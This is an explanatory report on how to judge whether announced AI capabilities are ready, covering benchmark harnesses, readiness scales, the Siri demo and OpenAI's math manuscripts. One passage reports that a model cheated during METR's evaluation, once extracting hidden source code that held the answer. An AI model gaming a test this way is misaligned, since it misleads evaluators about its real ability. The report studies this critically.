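# Judging whether an announced or partly released AI capability is ready

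## What it means to say an AI capability is ready

Capability evaluation means finding out what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can and cannot do. Developers do this to track progress and decide when to release a system, governments to look for dangers, and businesses to decide which work to hand over to AI. All of them often have to judge early. A developer may announce an ability before anyone outside can test it, give it first to a few chosen customers, or sell it while it still fails often.

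OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Its tasks are unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out alone. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

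Anyone who wants to use a number like 99.9% needs to know which model produced it, which harness the model ran in (the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions), which tasks it was given, how often it succeeds, and who can get the same result.

The harness mattered most for Astra. ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, published its own runs in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% in a harness that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Both scores are sound. The lower one is for comparing models under the same minimal interface, and the higher one shows how Astra performs with the features OpenAI built for it. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and points out that the benchmark's games have fixed, closed-ended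 rules, unlike most of the world.

OpenAI states in the small print of its launch post that it reports the best score at any effort setting, from a research set-up that may behave slightly differently from ChatGPT. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, came from a version without the usual safeguards. The version customers got at launch refuses to write such attacks.

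### Capability, reliability and readiness

*Capability* is what an AI system can do when someone sets it up properly and directs it at the task. *Reliability* is how consistently it succeeds across repeated attempts, small changes in the task and ordinary conditions. *Readiness* is whether the capability is reliable enough for a stated use, by stated users, under stated conditions, so calling a capability "ready" means very little unless the use is stated. Engineers grade readiness on formal scales.

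*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes an invented model that gets four attempts at each of ten tasks. At first it solves nine tasks every time and the tenth never. If it gets worse, it might solve six tasks every time and the other four never, which means it has lost capability. Or it might still solve each of the nine tasks on some attempts, but none on all four. In that case it can do everything it could do before, but no one can count on it for any task. An average can hide this difference, because six tasks solved four times each and 24 successes spread over nine tasks both give a success rate of 60% across the 40 attempts.

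The second model may be ready for a programmer who tests every attempt and keeps one that works, but it is not ready for a clinic that acts on the first answer.

OpenAI's "automated research intern" is a real case of the same kind. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it now had a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The same post reports that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had involved at least one human intervention. This is consistent with the announcement, which specified human direction, but the evidence supports only supervised use. It doesn't show that the system can be left to work alone for a week, as the word "intern" might suggest.

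In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) apply to AI a long philosophical debate about what it means to say that a person "can" do something. Roughly, they hold that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The quotation marks around "tried" are theirs, and they do not assume that models are agents.

Harding and Sharadin's running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. One correct verdict could be luck, so the definition requires reliable success. A wrong verdict in a badly lit room does not show that he lacks the skill. Even a perfect record does not show that he has it if he has seen all these vases before and memorised the labels, because then he is recognising vases, not detecting forgeries. Similarly, a language model told to answer 57 to whatever comes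 next will give the right answer to 23 + 34 without adding anything. Harding and Sharadin therefore reject what they take to be the field's working assumption, that a model has a capability whenever some set-up exists in which it reliably produces the right outputs.

This definition is demanding because someone has to establish what the model was doing, which its outputs alone may not show. It also counts much of reliability as part of capability, but it only requires success when the model is properly directed at the task. A customer needs the model to succeed even when the request is badly worded and nobody is nearby to fix the settings.

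Every AI test has background conditions, like the lighting in Kevin's room. Strictly, a *model* is a mathematical function with fixed parameters that scores the possible next pieces of a text. Harding and Sharadin treat everything outside that function as background conditions, though they admit this choice is largely conventional. A *checkpoint* is a saved version of a model, and testers and customers may get different ones. *Elicitation* is the effort testers put into prompts, tools, settings and computing budget to bring out a model's best performance. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls for an evaluation to specify the system's name and version, how the testers accessed it, and its settings, tools and budget.

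The same product name can refer to different versions and have different published scores. OpenAI used the name GPT-5.6 Sol, for Astra's predecessor, to cover one version in its programming interface and a slightly different one in ChatGPT's chat. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published in July, gives Sol's scores as 73.5% on ExploitBench and 33.7% on ExploitGym, a related test. The September tables for Astra list Sol's scores as 78.5% and 30.3%.

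### A score is an inference

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that a benchmark score is a conclusion rather than a direct measurement, and that it depends on a theory of what the capability is, which evaluators usually leave unstated.

The most common theory is also the simplest. It treats an observed score $\phi$ as the true score plus random error,

$$\phi = \theta + \epsilon,$$

and assumes that the errors average zero and have nothing to do with ability. Averaging over many questions then recovers $\theta$. Item response theory, which underlies many standardised exams, takes account of which questions the test-taker got right. In its usual form the chance of a correct answer to question $i$ is $\sigma(a_i\theta - b_i)$, where $b_i$ is the question's difficulty, $a_i$ is how strongly ability affects the answer, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Other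 theories split ability into separate skills and allow for slips and lucky guesses.

Jo and Wilson tested seven open models on eight tasks and analysed the results under four such theories. The first two theories mostly ranked the models alike. But one model had the same accuracy on two tasks and got a lower ability estimate on one of them because its questions were easier. Scores for "social reasoning" rose markedly once Jo and Wilson could attribute some failures to missing world knowledge.

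All these theories come from testing people, and they treat mistakes as noise. AI systems break that assumption, since a change of wording or settings can shift their results in one direction. Jo and Wilson therefore add terms for phrasing, settings and context:

$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \dots + \epsilon_i.$$

Asking more questions in the same set-up will not average out these shifts. With effort set to maximum in both harnesses, Astra scored 62.7% in one and 98.6% in the other. That 36-point difference is part of $g(c)$.

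Until a newly announced system has a record showing whether its benchmark scores predict failures in use, only theory connects the test to the use. An engineer could object that benchmarks exist to give a quick, comparable number and that theory would only slow things down, or that the real test of a benchmark is whether it predicts what happens in use. Jo and Wilson partly accept both objections, but reply that even a quick number rests on assumptions, which start to mislead when people reuse the number for other purposes. For judging readiness, the objection about prediction is the stronger one, because a score that forecast failures would be useful even if nobody could name the skill behind it.

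Capability estimates also depend on scoring rules. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, meaning how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Sol cheated often, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating runs as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement, but it still concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

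### From announcement to general release

Outsiders can check different things at different stages of a system's development. At the earliest stage, there is only a stated aim. In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said an "intern-level" research assistant was plausible by the following September, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. At that point, outsiders could check only whether the aim was specific enough that OpenAI could be shown to have missed it. When OpenAI declared the goal met, it published a definition and some methods, but outsiders could not rerun the evaluation, which relied on its own staff's usage and an AI classifier that judged which tasks had succeeded.

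The next stage is usually a restricted release, open only to selected organisations or testers. Developers often call this a preview, though some also use the term for products that are open to everyone but still changing. GPT-5.6 entered a restricted preview on 26 June 2026. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that access was limited to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US* put the number of partners at 20. They could use the models through OpenAI's programming interface and its coding tool Codex but not in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*. The company published a selection of scores and promised more later. It also wanted to learn whether its safeguards would interfere with legitimate work.

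Partners can try a system on their own tasks, which is better evidence than a chart, but they are a chosen group. Specialist testers may see more. METR, for example, had the final checkpoint and the model's raw reasoning, but it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

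The general release on 9 July included full score tables and let outsiders run their own tests. OpenAI's text credited Sol with 92.2% on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, but the table lists that score under "Ultra", a setting that coordinates several agents. Sol by itself scored 90.4%. Free users of Codex got a smaller model, Terra. Published figures can also change after launch. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI revised five of Astra's.

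### Two errors and what they cost

*Over-crediting* means judging that a system has a capability, or is ready for a use, when it is not (a false positive). *Under-crediting* means judging that a system lacks a capability it has, or keeping a low verdict after the system has improved (a false negative). Sol's early scores on ARC-AGI-3 made it easy to under-credit. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness, and 38.3% after the company switched on two settings it already used in its own products.

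Misjudging a capability harms different people depending on the direction of the error and the kind of capability. Overestimating a product harms the customer and anyone who depends on the customer's work, but the developer has already made the sale. When customers underestimate a product, they miss out on its help and the developer loses business, so developers have good reason to look for overlooked performance. With dangerous capabilities, the pattern is nearly reversed. If everyone underrates a model's skill at breaking into computers, the victims may be people who never used it, whereas overrating that skill leaves the developer and its legitimate users with safeguards they did not need.

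Some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Say that rightly relying on a system gains 1 and wrongly relying on it loses 9, and let $p$ be the probability that the system is up to the job. Relying on it has an expected value of

$$p - 9(1-p) = 10p - 9,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 90%. Now say that preparing for a dangerous capability costs 1 in any case, and averts a loss of 20 if the capability is real. Preparing is worth $20p - 1$, which is positive as soon as $p$ is above 5%. Someone who puts both probabilities at 50% should expect to lose 4 by relying and to gain 9 by preparing. "Not ready to use" and "ready enough to prepare for" can both be right, on the same evidence.

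The stakes in this example are invented, and the thresholds depend on them. If a user can check the output easily, so that the loss from a mistake is 1 instead of 9, relying on the capability makes sense when its chance of success is above 50%.

The two probabilities also concern slightly different things. A user asks whether the system will work under ordinary conditions, often on the first try, while someone preparing for an attack has to ask whether anybody could make it work with the best set-up and as many tries as they like. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. At the stakes above, 88% is too low for a user who must trust the first answer, but the 12% failure rate is no reassurance to someone defending against an attacker who can try four times and see which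 attempt worked.

OpenAI's practice partly follows this logic. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company is "treating" the models as High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and describes safeguards to match. OpenAI also reports that on 7 August 2026 it confined Astra to more secure research environments because of preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week, but other models took up about 85% of what was freed, so the precaution left little hardware idle. By the launch on 3 September, the company had concluded that Astra met its Critical threshold.

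## Readiness scales taken from engineering

NASA introduced the Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs) to help plan its space technology, decades before the current AI companies existed. The nine-step scale runs from a basic principle to a system in service. The European Commission adapted it for research funding and still uses it. According to ERA-LEARN's *EC Report on Technology Readiness Levels (TRL) to analyse Technology Progression*, most projects in Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, begin at TRL 1 to 3, and almost half reach TRL 6 to 8 by the end.

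A technology moves up the scale when it works in more realistic surroundings. The table follows the definitions in *AI Watch* (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022), a report for the European Commission.

| Surroundings | TRL | What the developers have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 1 | Basic principles, for example in a paper study |
| | 2 | A possible application, still speculative |
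| | 3 | Experiments or analysis that support separate parts of the idea |
| | 4 | Parts that work together in the laboratory |
| "Relevant environment" (close to real conditions, or a simulation of them) | 5 | Parts that work together there |
| | 6 | A prototype that works there |
| Operation | 7 | A prototype that works in the real setting, such as a clinic or a vehicle |
| | 8 | The finished system, meeting its specification |
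| | 9 | The finished system, working in actual use |

A good benchmark score does not correspond directly to a readiness level. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues describe a face recognition system that scores 70% on a test. That could be enough for some applications and so look like proof of TRL 7, but most of the errors might occur on one kind of picture, such as noisy ones. They would require a score of about 99% instead. A system that reaches TRL 9 may not keep that level, since general use can expose flaws that force the developer to withdraw it and reconsider its level.

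### A version for machine learning

A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from data, so it can start to fail when the data change, even if the code stays the same. Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021) adapted the NASA scale to account for this in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*. Their levels run from 0 to 9 and do not line up exactly with NASA's.

Levels 0 to 2 are research, which moves from an idea with sound mathematics to small experiments on sample data and then to tests in a simulated setting. At Level 3 the team rewrites its research code as a proper prototype, and at Level 4 it tries the prototype on real data from a possible application. Level 5 is the handover from researchers to a product team, where many projects stall. Level 6 produces code fit for users, and Level 7 connects it to existing systems. Level 8 is final trials, which may include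 running the model on live data without acting on its outputs. Level 9 is deployment, with constant monitoring.

A technology must pass a review before it moves to the next level. The reviewers either pass it or list what it still needs. At Level 0 the only reviewer is the head of the research team, while the Level 8 panel represents everyone with a stake in the product.

Each technology also has a record card that lists its owners, data, known weaknesses and intended use. Lavin and colleagues give a sample card for a system that examines slides of brain tissue. The system classifies the five main brain cancer types with over 97% accuracy but is at Level 4, probably much lower than someone would guess from the accuracy alone. According to the card, the model would need retraining for a new source of images, a human expert has to stay involved, and nobody has validated the system for other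 diseases.

Lavin and colleagues also allow technologies to move down the scale, which they call a "switchback". A team may discover a gap when it joins parts together, or reviewers may send one component back for more research. After any change to a component of a deployed system, the team must go back to Level 7 or earlier. *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML* (Lavin and Renard, 2020), an earlier version of the scheme, describes how an optimisation algorithm went from a mathematical idea to a tool for positioning solar panels. Once the tool was in use, logs and user feedback led to new features, which started again at Level 6, and to new research ideas, which started at Level 3.

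Another of Lavin and colleagues' examples, a network of cameras that looks for meteors, shows why monitoring matters. The system had reached Level 9, but fireflies and other insects caused false meteor detections at stations in Australia and New Zealand.

Lavin and colleagues call their approach "proven", which is too strong. They cite projects, mostly their own, that used the readiness levels and went well, but they do not compare these with similar projects that did not use them. The examples show that teams can work this way, but not that a higher level predicts fewer failures.

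### The least ready part

On Lavin and colleagues' scale, a system's level is the lowest level of any of its parts. This matters a lot for AI agents, which combine a model with software tools to carry out tasks.

A shop might build an agent to issue refunds. The model already runs in many other products, so it might be at Level 9. The link to the payment system has passed its integration tests and is at Level 7. The monitor that should catch wrong refunds has only worked on simulated orders, which puts it, and therefore the whole agent, at Level 2. Improving the monitor could raise the agent to Level 7, the level of the payment link, but improving the model would not raise it.

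Even the model's 9 is generous, because the model reached that level in other products. Lavin and colleagues suggest that a team using an off-the-shelf model could start it at Level 3 and then test it thoroughly on the team's own data. The shop may also need to grade the instructions it gives the model. *Prompt Readiness Levels (PRL)* (2026) proposes a separate nine-level scale for these.

The lowest-part rule gives only an upper limit, because a whole system can do worse than any of its parts. If three parts each work 95% of the time, fail independently and all have to work, the agent succeeds about 86% of the time ($0.95^3 \approx 0.857$). Failures can also go unnoticed. In a recycling app that Lavin and colleagues describe, a slight decline in the first image model might not matter much as long as the user's own input follows it, until an unusual picture makes the whole app fail. The US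 Army has considered separate "integration readiness levels" for how well parts fit together. At a workshop on the idea, summarised in the National Academies' *Integration Readiness Levels* (2024), one speaker wondered whether such levels could measure how much integration varies from system to system.

### Readiness and generality

Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in the first edition of *AI Watch*, charted how the readiness of AI technologies varies with their generality. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that roams the floor is a finished product, but a robot that tidies the whole house, with children and pets around, is not. For each technology, they put versions of increasing generality along one axis and the TRL of each version on the other. They judged the levels themselves, with a panel of experts to check them, and always rated the best team or company in the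 field. Most of the curves sloped down, because narrow versions had reached TRL 9 while general ones were still in the laboratory.

The 2022 edition kept this finding. It put simple customer-service chatbots at TRL 9, voice assistants such as Siri at TRL 7 to 9, and a fully open-ended assistant that learns its user's routines at TRL 1 to 3. Fully automatic translation was at TRL 9 if low quality was acceptable, but high-quality translation without human help was at TRL 1 to 3, even in restricted subjects. A system can therefore reach the top of the scale with poor output if the intended use tolerates it. In the new edition, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also rated large models trained on text, images and other data. They rated these highly on language tasks, but put them at TRL 3 to 5 beyond language and TRL 1 to 3 for reasoning and common sense.

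That last rating is now badly out of date. OpenAI's staff already use the company's automated research intern in their own work. This is reasoning in operation under human direction, so it rates at least TRL 7. The European Commission's page for the AI Watch project lists no key report later than 2022 and warns that the data in its dashboards date from 2020. Anyone who cites the project's charts as a picture of current AI is underestimating what AI can do.

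The trade-off between generality and readiness has probably survived in a different form. In 2020 a company reached TRL 9 by building a narrow product. Now it can sell one general model, but people can safely use it only for a narrow range of tasks, which for the research intern means supervised work.

### Minimum standards and an automatic classifier

A system can also work in its real setting and still be unfit for use, for example because its operators don't understand it or nobody has the authority to switch it off. Browne, Pike and Bailey (2024) designed their AI Readiness Level for national security programmes with such gaps in mind (*A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments*). It sets minimum standards in five areas, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in another.

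*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) describes five aspects of AI readiness. *Alignment* means that the system does what its commanders intend and stays within their rules. *Justified confidence* means that test results, including those under stress, support trusting the system. *Governance* means oversight throughout the system's life, including a way to stop it. *Data readiness* means that the training and test data suit the mission, so a drone trained only on summer images would score low for winter flights. *Human readiness* means that operators know how to use the system and when to doubt it.

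These standards are still loose. Browne and Bailey accept that deciding what is "aligned enough" is partly a value judgement, and that governance needs more concrete indicators. They would also let commanders deploy a system that only partly meets one standard if the need is urgent, as long as the shortfall is recorded.

*RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) reports that commercially mature systems, at TRL 9, scored as low as 1 on this scale. But Browne and colleagues write that they applied their framework to hypothetical systems. The low scores therefore show how the scale would treat a mature product with serious gaps, not how many real products have them.

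Vasquez and colleagues wanted to assign levels automatically from a written description. Their August 2026 classifier, RAIL, uses a nine-level scale of their own, which combines the AI Watch levels, Lavin and colleagues' levels and a third scheme that concentrates on data. One language model reads the description and proposes a level $\ell$, based on the most realistic setting in which the system has worked. Six others each look for one kind of problem, such as poor data or unclear legal rights to use them, and set a cap $c_i$ of 9 (no problem), 6 or 4. Ordinary program code then takes the minimum,

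$$\ell^* = \min(\ell, c_1, \dots, c_6, \rho),$$

where $\rho$ is 7 for a system in a regulated field with no stated certification, and 9 otherwise. A final "chief" model can lower the result but can't raise it.

The test data were ten master's and doctoral theses from one Mexican institution. No expert had graded them, so Vasquez and colleagues could measure how far the methods disagreed but not how accurate RAIL was. A single model using the AI Watch levels gave an average of 6.2, and RAIL gave 4.5. The single model put one thesis at TRL 7 because its algorithm had reconstructed one real object with a real camera. RAIL was also stricter on a thesis about detecting tomatoes, which it lowered from 5 to 4 after one of its models found a sentence admitting that the validation data were unbalanced. The lower grades look more sensible for student projects, but that is a judgement about theses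 in general, not a check against correct grades. Vasquez and colleagues cite an earlier automatic assistant that was compared with experts. It matched the experts' TRL exactly for four of eight prototypes and came within one level for three more.

RAIL caps the level only when a description mentions a problem. A developer who discloses unbalanced data gets a 4, but might get a 5 by not mentioning it. This weakness would matter more for product announcements than for theses.

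### One model, many uses

All these scales assume that a product has a specified use and stays the same long enough to climb them. That is true of a satellite part but not of a general-purpose model. GPT-6 Astra followed GPT-5.6 after only eight weeks, and customers can put either to thousands of uses. Astra is "at TRL 9" in the sense that people use it, but a clinic can learn almost nothing from that about whether the model is ready for the clinic's own purposes.

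Defenders of the scales reply that a level applies to a specific use. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues say that machine translation has no TRL until someone states how general the translation has to be. Vasquez and colleagues grade a system against the breadth claimed in its description, so narrow evidence for a broad claim earns a lower level. This reply partly answers the objection. The clinic needs only one level, for one use. Nobody needs thousands of assessments, because mistakes do little harm in most uses, and Lavin and colleagues themselves think their full process may be overkill for simple cases.

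It does leave the clinic with a practical problem, because a proper review needs both the developer's knowledge of how the model was built and the clinic's knowledge of its patients. Levels for each use can also be gamed. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn that when funders ask for a high TRL, researchers are tempted to solve a simplified version of the problem. A company could likewise earn its level on a narrow use and then advertise the model for a broad one.

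Assigning levels per use doesn't solve the problem of models changing quickly. Under Lavin and colleagues' rule, every product that moves to a new model returns to Level 7. If the clinic takes three months to repeat its tests, Astra will arrive before it has finished testing GPT-5.6. The clinic can stay with the old checkpoint, if OpenAI still offers it, and go without the improvements. Or it can switch at once and keep the old level, which over-credits a system that nobody has tested there.

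The best answer is probably to make the return through earlier readiness levels quick. Lavin and colleagues recommend testing each successive model on a fixed "golden dataset", and a computer can run much of that testing overnight. The tests will catch the failures the clinic thought to include. Finding new kinds of failure takes longer, as does retraining the staff, which Browne and Bailey would count as part of readiness.

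## Demonstrations, previews and single achievements

People who watch a launch event or read about a breakthrough usually see only a success, whereas a clinic that tests a model on its own cases knows how many it tried and how many the model got wrong. A genuine success proves that the system can do the task at least once, which matters a great deal when experts doubted that any system could. It doesn't show how many attempts the developer made, how much people helped, who chose the task or what the work cost.

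Hidden attempts can distort the picture badly. If a system succeeds on each attempt with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A system that works 5% of the time has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. An audience that sees only the successful attempt can't tell this system from one that works every time.

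In August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that an internal version of Astra had produced new results on ten research problems. The company disclosed some of the human help, saying that people working with the same model had turned the arguments into manuscripts. It also said that the tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) read this as the price of each problem and remarked that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If it tried a hundred problems to solve ten, and spent the same on each, each solution cost ten times as much.

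OpenAI first said that the ten problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, and OpenAI changed its wording. One of the critics, the mathematician Stephen Miller, argues that the company effectively plagiarised his research. The dispute matters for judging the model as well as for assigning credit, because finishing an argument that others recently advanced is a different achievement from reviving one that has been stuck for ten years, even if the final theorem is the same.

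### Apple's personalised Siri

In June 2024 Apple previewed a new version of Siri, its voice assistant, that would use personal information on the phone, recognise what was on the screen and carry out actions inside apps. Apple showed a user asking about their mother's flight and lunch reservation, and Siri finding the details in the Mail and Messages apps, according to MacRumors' *Siri Settlement Approved* (2026). The flight question is harder than it sounds because Siri has to pick the current trip rather than one from last December, look up the flight's live status, and be right often enough that the user can rely on it when driving to the airport.

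In *Something Is Rotten in the State of Cupertino* (Gruber, 2025), John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, distinguishes four stages of "doneness" for announced features. At stage 1, the company's staff demonstrate a feature to journalists. At stage 2, outsiders try it under supervision. At stage 3, they run a test version on their own devices, and at stage 4 ordinary customers have it.

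After the June 2024 event, Apple staff demonstrated several other AI features live to small groups of journalists. Gruber asked whether a tool that made emails friendlier gave the same result every time. The presenter said no and, as Gruber recalls, ran it again, which changed a few words. This was good evidence that the tool was really running. Apple had been able to demonstrate in this way every AI feature that it had released to customers by March 2025. The journalists saw no demonstration of the personalised Siri, only the video, so Gruber puts it at stage 0.

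Apple nevertheless promoted the feature when it launched the iPhone 16 that September, and made a television commercial about it. On 7 March 2025 the company announced a delay. In a statement printed in Daring Fireball's *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (2025), Apple said the work was taking longer than it had thought and that it expected to release the features "in the coming year". Apple also withdrew the commercial.

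Accounts differ on what existed in June 2024. Gruber called the video a concept video and presumed the features did not work. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, denies this. He told Ulanoff (2025), in *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence*, that the videos showed a working first version, which Apple had been confident of releasing by December or, failing that, by spring. Months of further work did not make it good enough, so Apple moved to a different architecture. In another interview, quoted by Cult of Mac, he said Apple had filmed "real working software".

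A leak from inside Apple suggests how both men could be partly right. Willison (2025) quotes a Bloomberg report that Apple's Siri chief had told staff that the technology worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. A film crew can work around that by repeating takes. If each take succeeds two-thirds of the time, there is a 96% chance that at least one of three will succeed. The software of June 2024 may well have been worse, but even at a success rate of one in five, ten takes would produce a usable one 89% of the time. A customer who asked five such questions a day in March 2025 would have had one or two failures a day. So a genuine video would have shown that Siri could answer the question about the flight, but buyers could have learned almost nothing from it about whether Siri would answer their own questions.

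Readiness also depended on whose standard applied. According to the same report, the Siri chief told staff that competitors might have launched the features in that state or worse.

Customers sued Apple, alleging that it had promoted capabilities that "did not exist at the time", according to the complaint quoted in WSOC-TV's *Apple agrees to $250M settlement in Siri class action suit* (2026). Apple agreed to pay $250 million without admitting wrongdoing, and a judge gave preliminary approval in July 2026. People who bought an iPhone 15 Pro or any iPhone 16 in the United States between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025 can claim $25 per phone, or up to $95 if few people apply. Levine's *Apple Intelligence Settlement* (2026) gives the deadline as 21 December 2026. MacTech's *Apple’s class action lawsuit over the delayed ‘more personalized’ Siri* (2026) reports that a shareholder sued separately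 in June 2025, alleging that Apple's statements about Siri had hurt its share price. Because Apple settled with its customers, their case did not establish how well the software worked in 2024.

When Apple made its second announcement, introducing "Siri AI" on 8 June, it let developers test the feature the same day (Apple, 2026), so this time the feature started at Gruber's stage 3. Outsiders could try it on their own data, as Jones (2026) did in *I tested the new Siri AI against Apple's claims* by repeating the demonstrations from Apple's event. SlashGear's *We Tried The New Siri Beta* (2026) found the assistant effectively on par with the 2024 video, despite "plenty of misfires". In Techlicious' *Is the new Siri really better?*, Siri found no record of calls from someone who had phoned several times in recent weeks. These trials are too informal to give a success rate, but they are much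 better evidence than the video because the reviewers chose the questions and Apple had never seen the data.

The personalised Siri is no longer vaporware, though it isn't available everywhere. Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish* reports that the English version reached the public on 14 September 2026, two years and three months after the first preview. Version 27.2 of Apple's operating systems added the five languages in that title. However, ifun.de's *Siri AI* (2026) reports that the assistant is still in beta, does not support German, and remains blocked on iPhones and iPads in the European Union.

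### 722 manuscripts from 4,000 problems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Unlike most demonstrations, this one came with a count of the problems tried. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and published the results it considered significant enough. The company grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results, which solve or make progress on open problems. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%.

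Readers who see only the 372 might think that the model could solve almost any open problem. It would be a worse mistake to read the 9% alone as a poor exam mark, because these were research questions that mathematicians had not answered. The batch includes famous ones, such as the free group factor problem, which had been open since the 1940s.

The 9% is only a rough success rate. It is too high as a measure of how often the model solves problems, because it counts partial progress as well as full solutions. It also leaves out any correct results that OpenAI thought too minor to publish, so it is too low as a measure of how often the model finds something new. It doesn't measure how the model would do on problems that somebody else picked. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians doubted that anyone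 at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, and suggested that the model had proposed them. OpenAI did not answer a journalist's question about this. If the model did choose some of its own problems, it may have favoured ones that suited its methods.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. With that list, mathematicians could see whether the model fails mostly in certain fields or on certain kinds of question. They could also better estimate how much computing power each result requires. OpenAI says that the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chat service. If the model spent as long on each of the 4,000 problems, the total would be about 32 hours for each of the 372 families.

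### What a checked proof settles

Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results in the manuscripts came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

Lean tests whether each line of a proof follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier lines. A proof that passes is correct whether the model found it at once or after a thousand failures, and whether or not a mathematician helped. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the problem they meant, and to judge whether the answer is interesting.

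For the same reason, the check does not show how often the model succeeds. The model could have produced a hundred checked proofs by attempting a hundred problems or a hundred thousand, and only a record of its failures would show which.

People had to check the proofs that had no Lean code, and some were wrong. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Three out of 722 is 0.4%, but that counts only errors found within a day and serious enough for withdrawal. Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Reading them all will take a long time. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios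 matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty in his own area, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one with a Lean check.

A low success rate does much less harm when a computer can reject the failures. A mathematician with a list of 4,000 problems and a proof checker could benefit greatly from a model that solves 9% of them, and would lose only computing time on the rest. Siri's users had no such checker. Someone who asked when a flight would land could confirm the answer only by looking it up, which was the work Siri was supposed to save them.

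### Open-world evaluations

In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) try to turn the single impressive achievement into a proper method of evaluation. They start from existing experiments. Anthropic, for example, had a team of AI agents write a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) for about $20,000, and let another agent run a small office shop with real customers and money. Such experiments are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times. Kapoor and colleagues call them open-world evaluations and use five dimensions to distinguish them from ordinary benchmarks.

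| Dimension | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Sealed test environment | Live users, services or platforms |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human effort | Days or weeks, in many steps that depend on each other |
| Number of tasks | Large collection | One or a few |
| Human intervention | Only to set up the test | Allowed when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test |
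| Method of evaluation | One overall score | Close reading of the logs of what the agent did |

No single row is decisive. For example, Kapoor and colleagues include the compiler experiment, even though it took place in a sealed environment, because it resembles the right-hand column in other ways.

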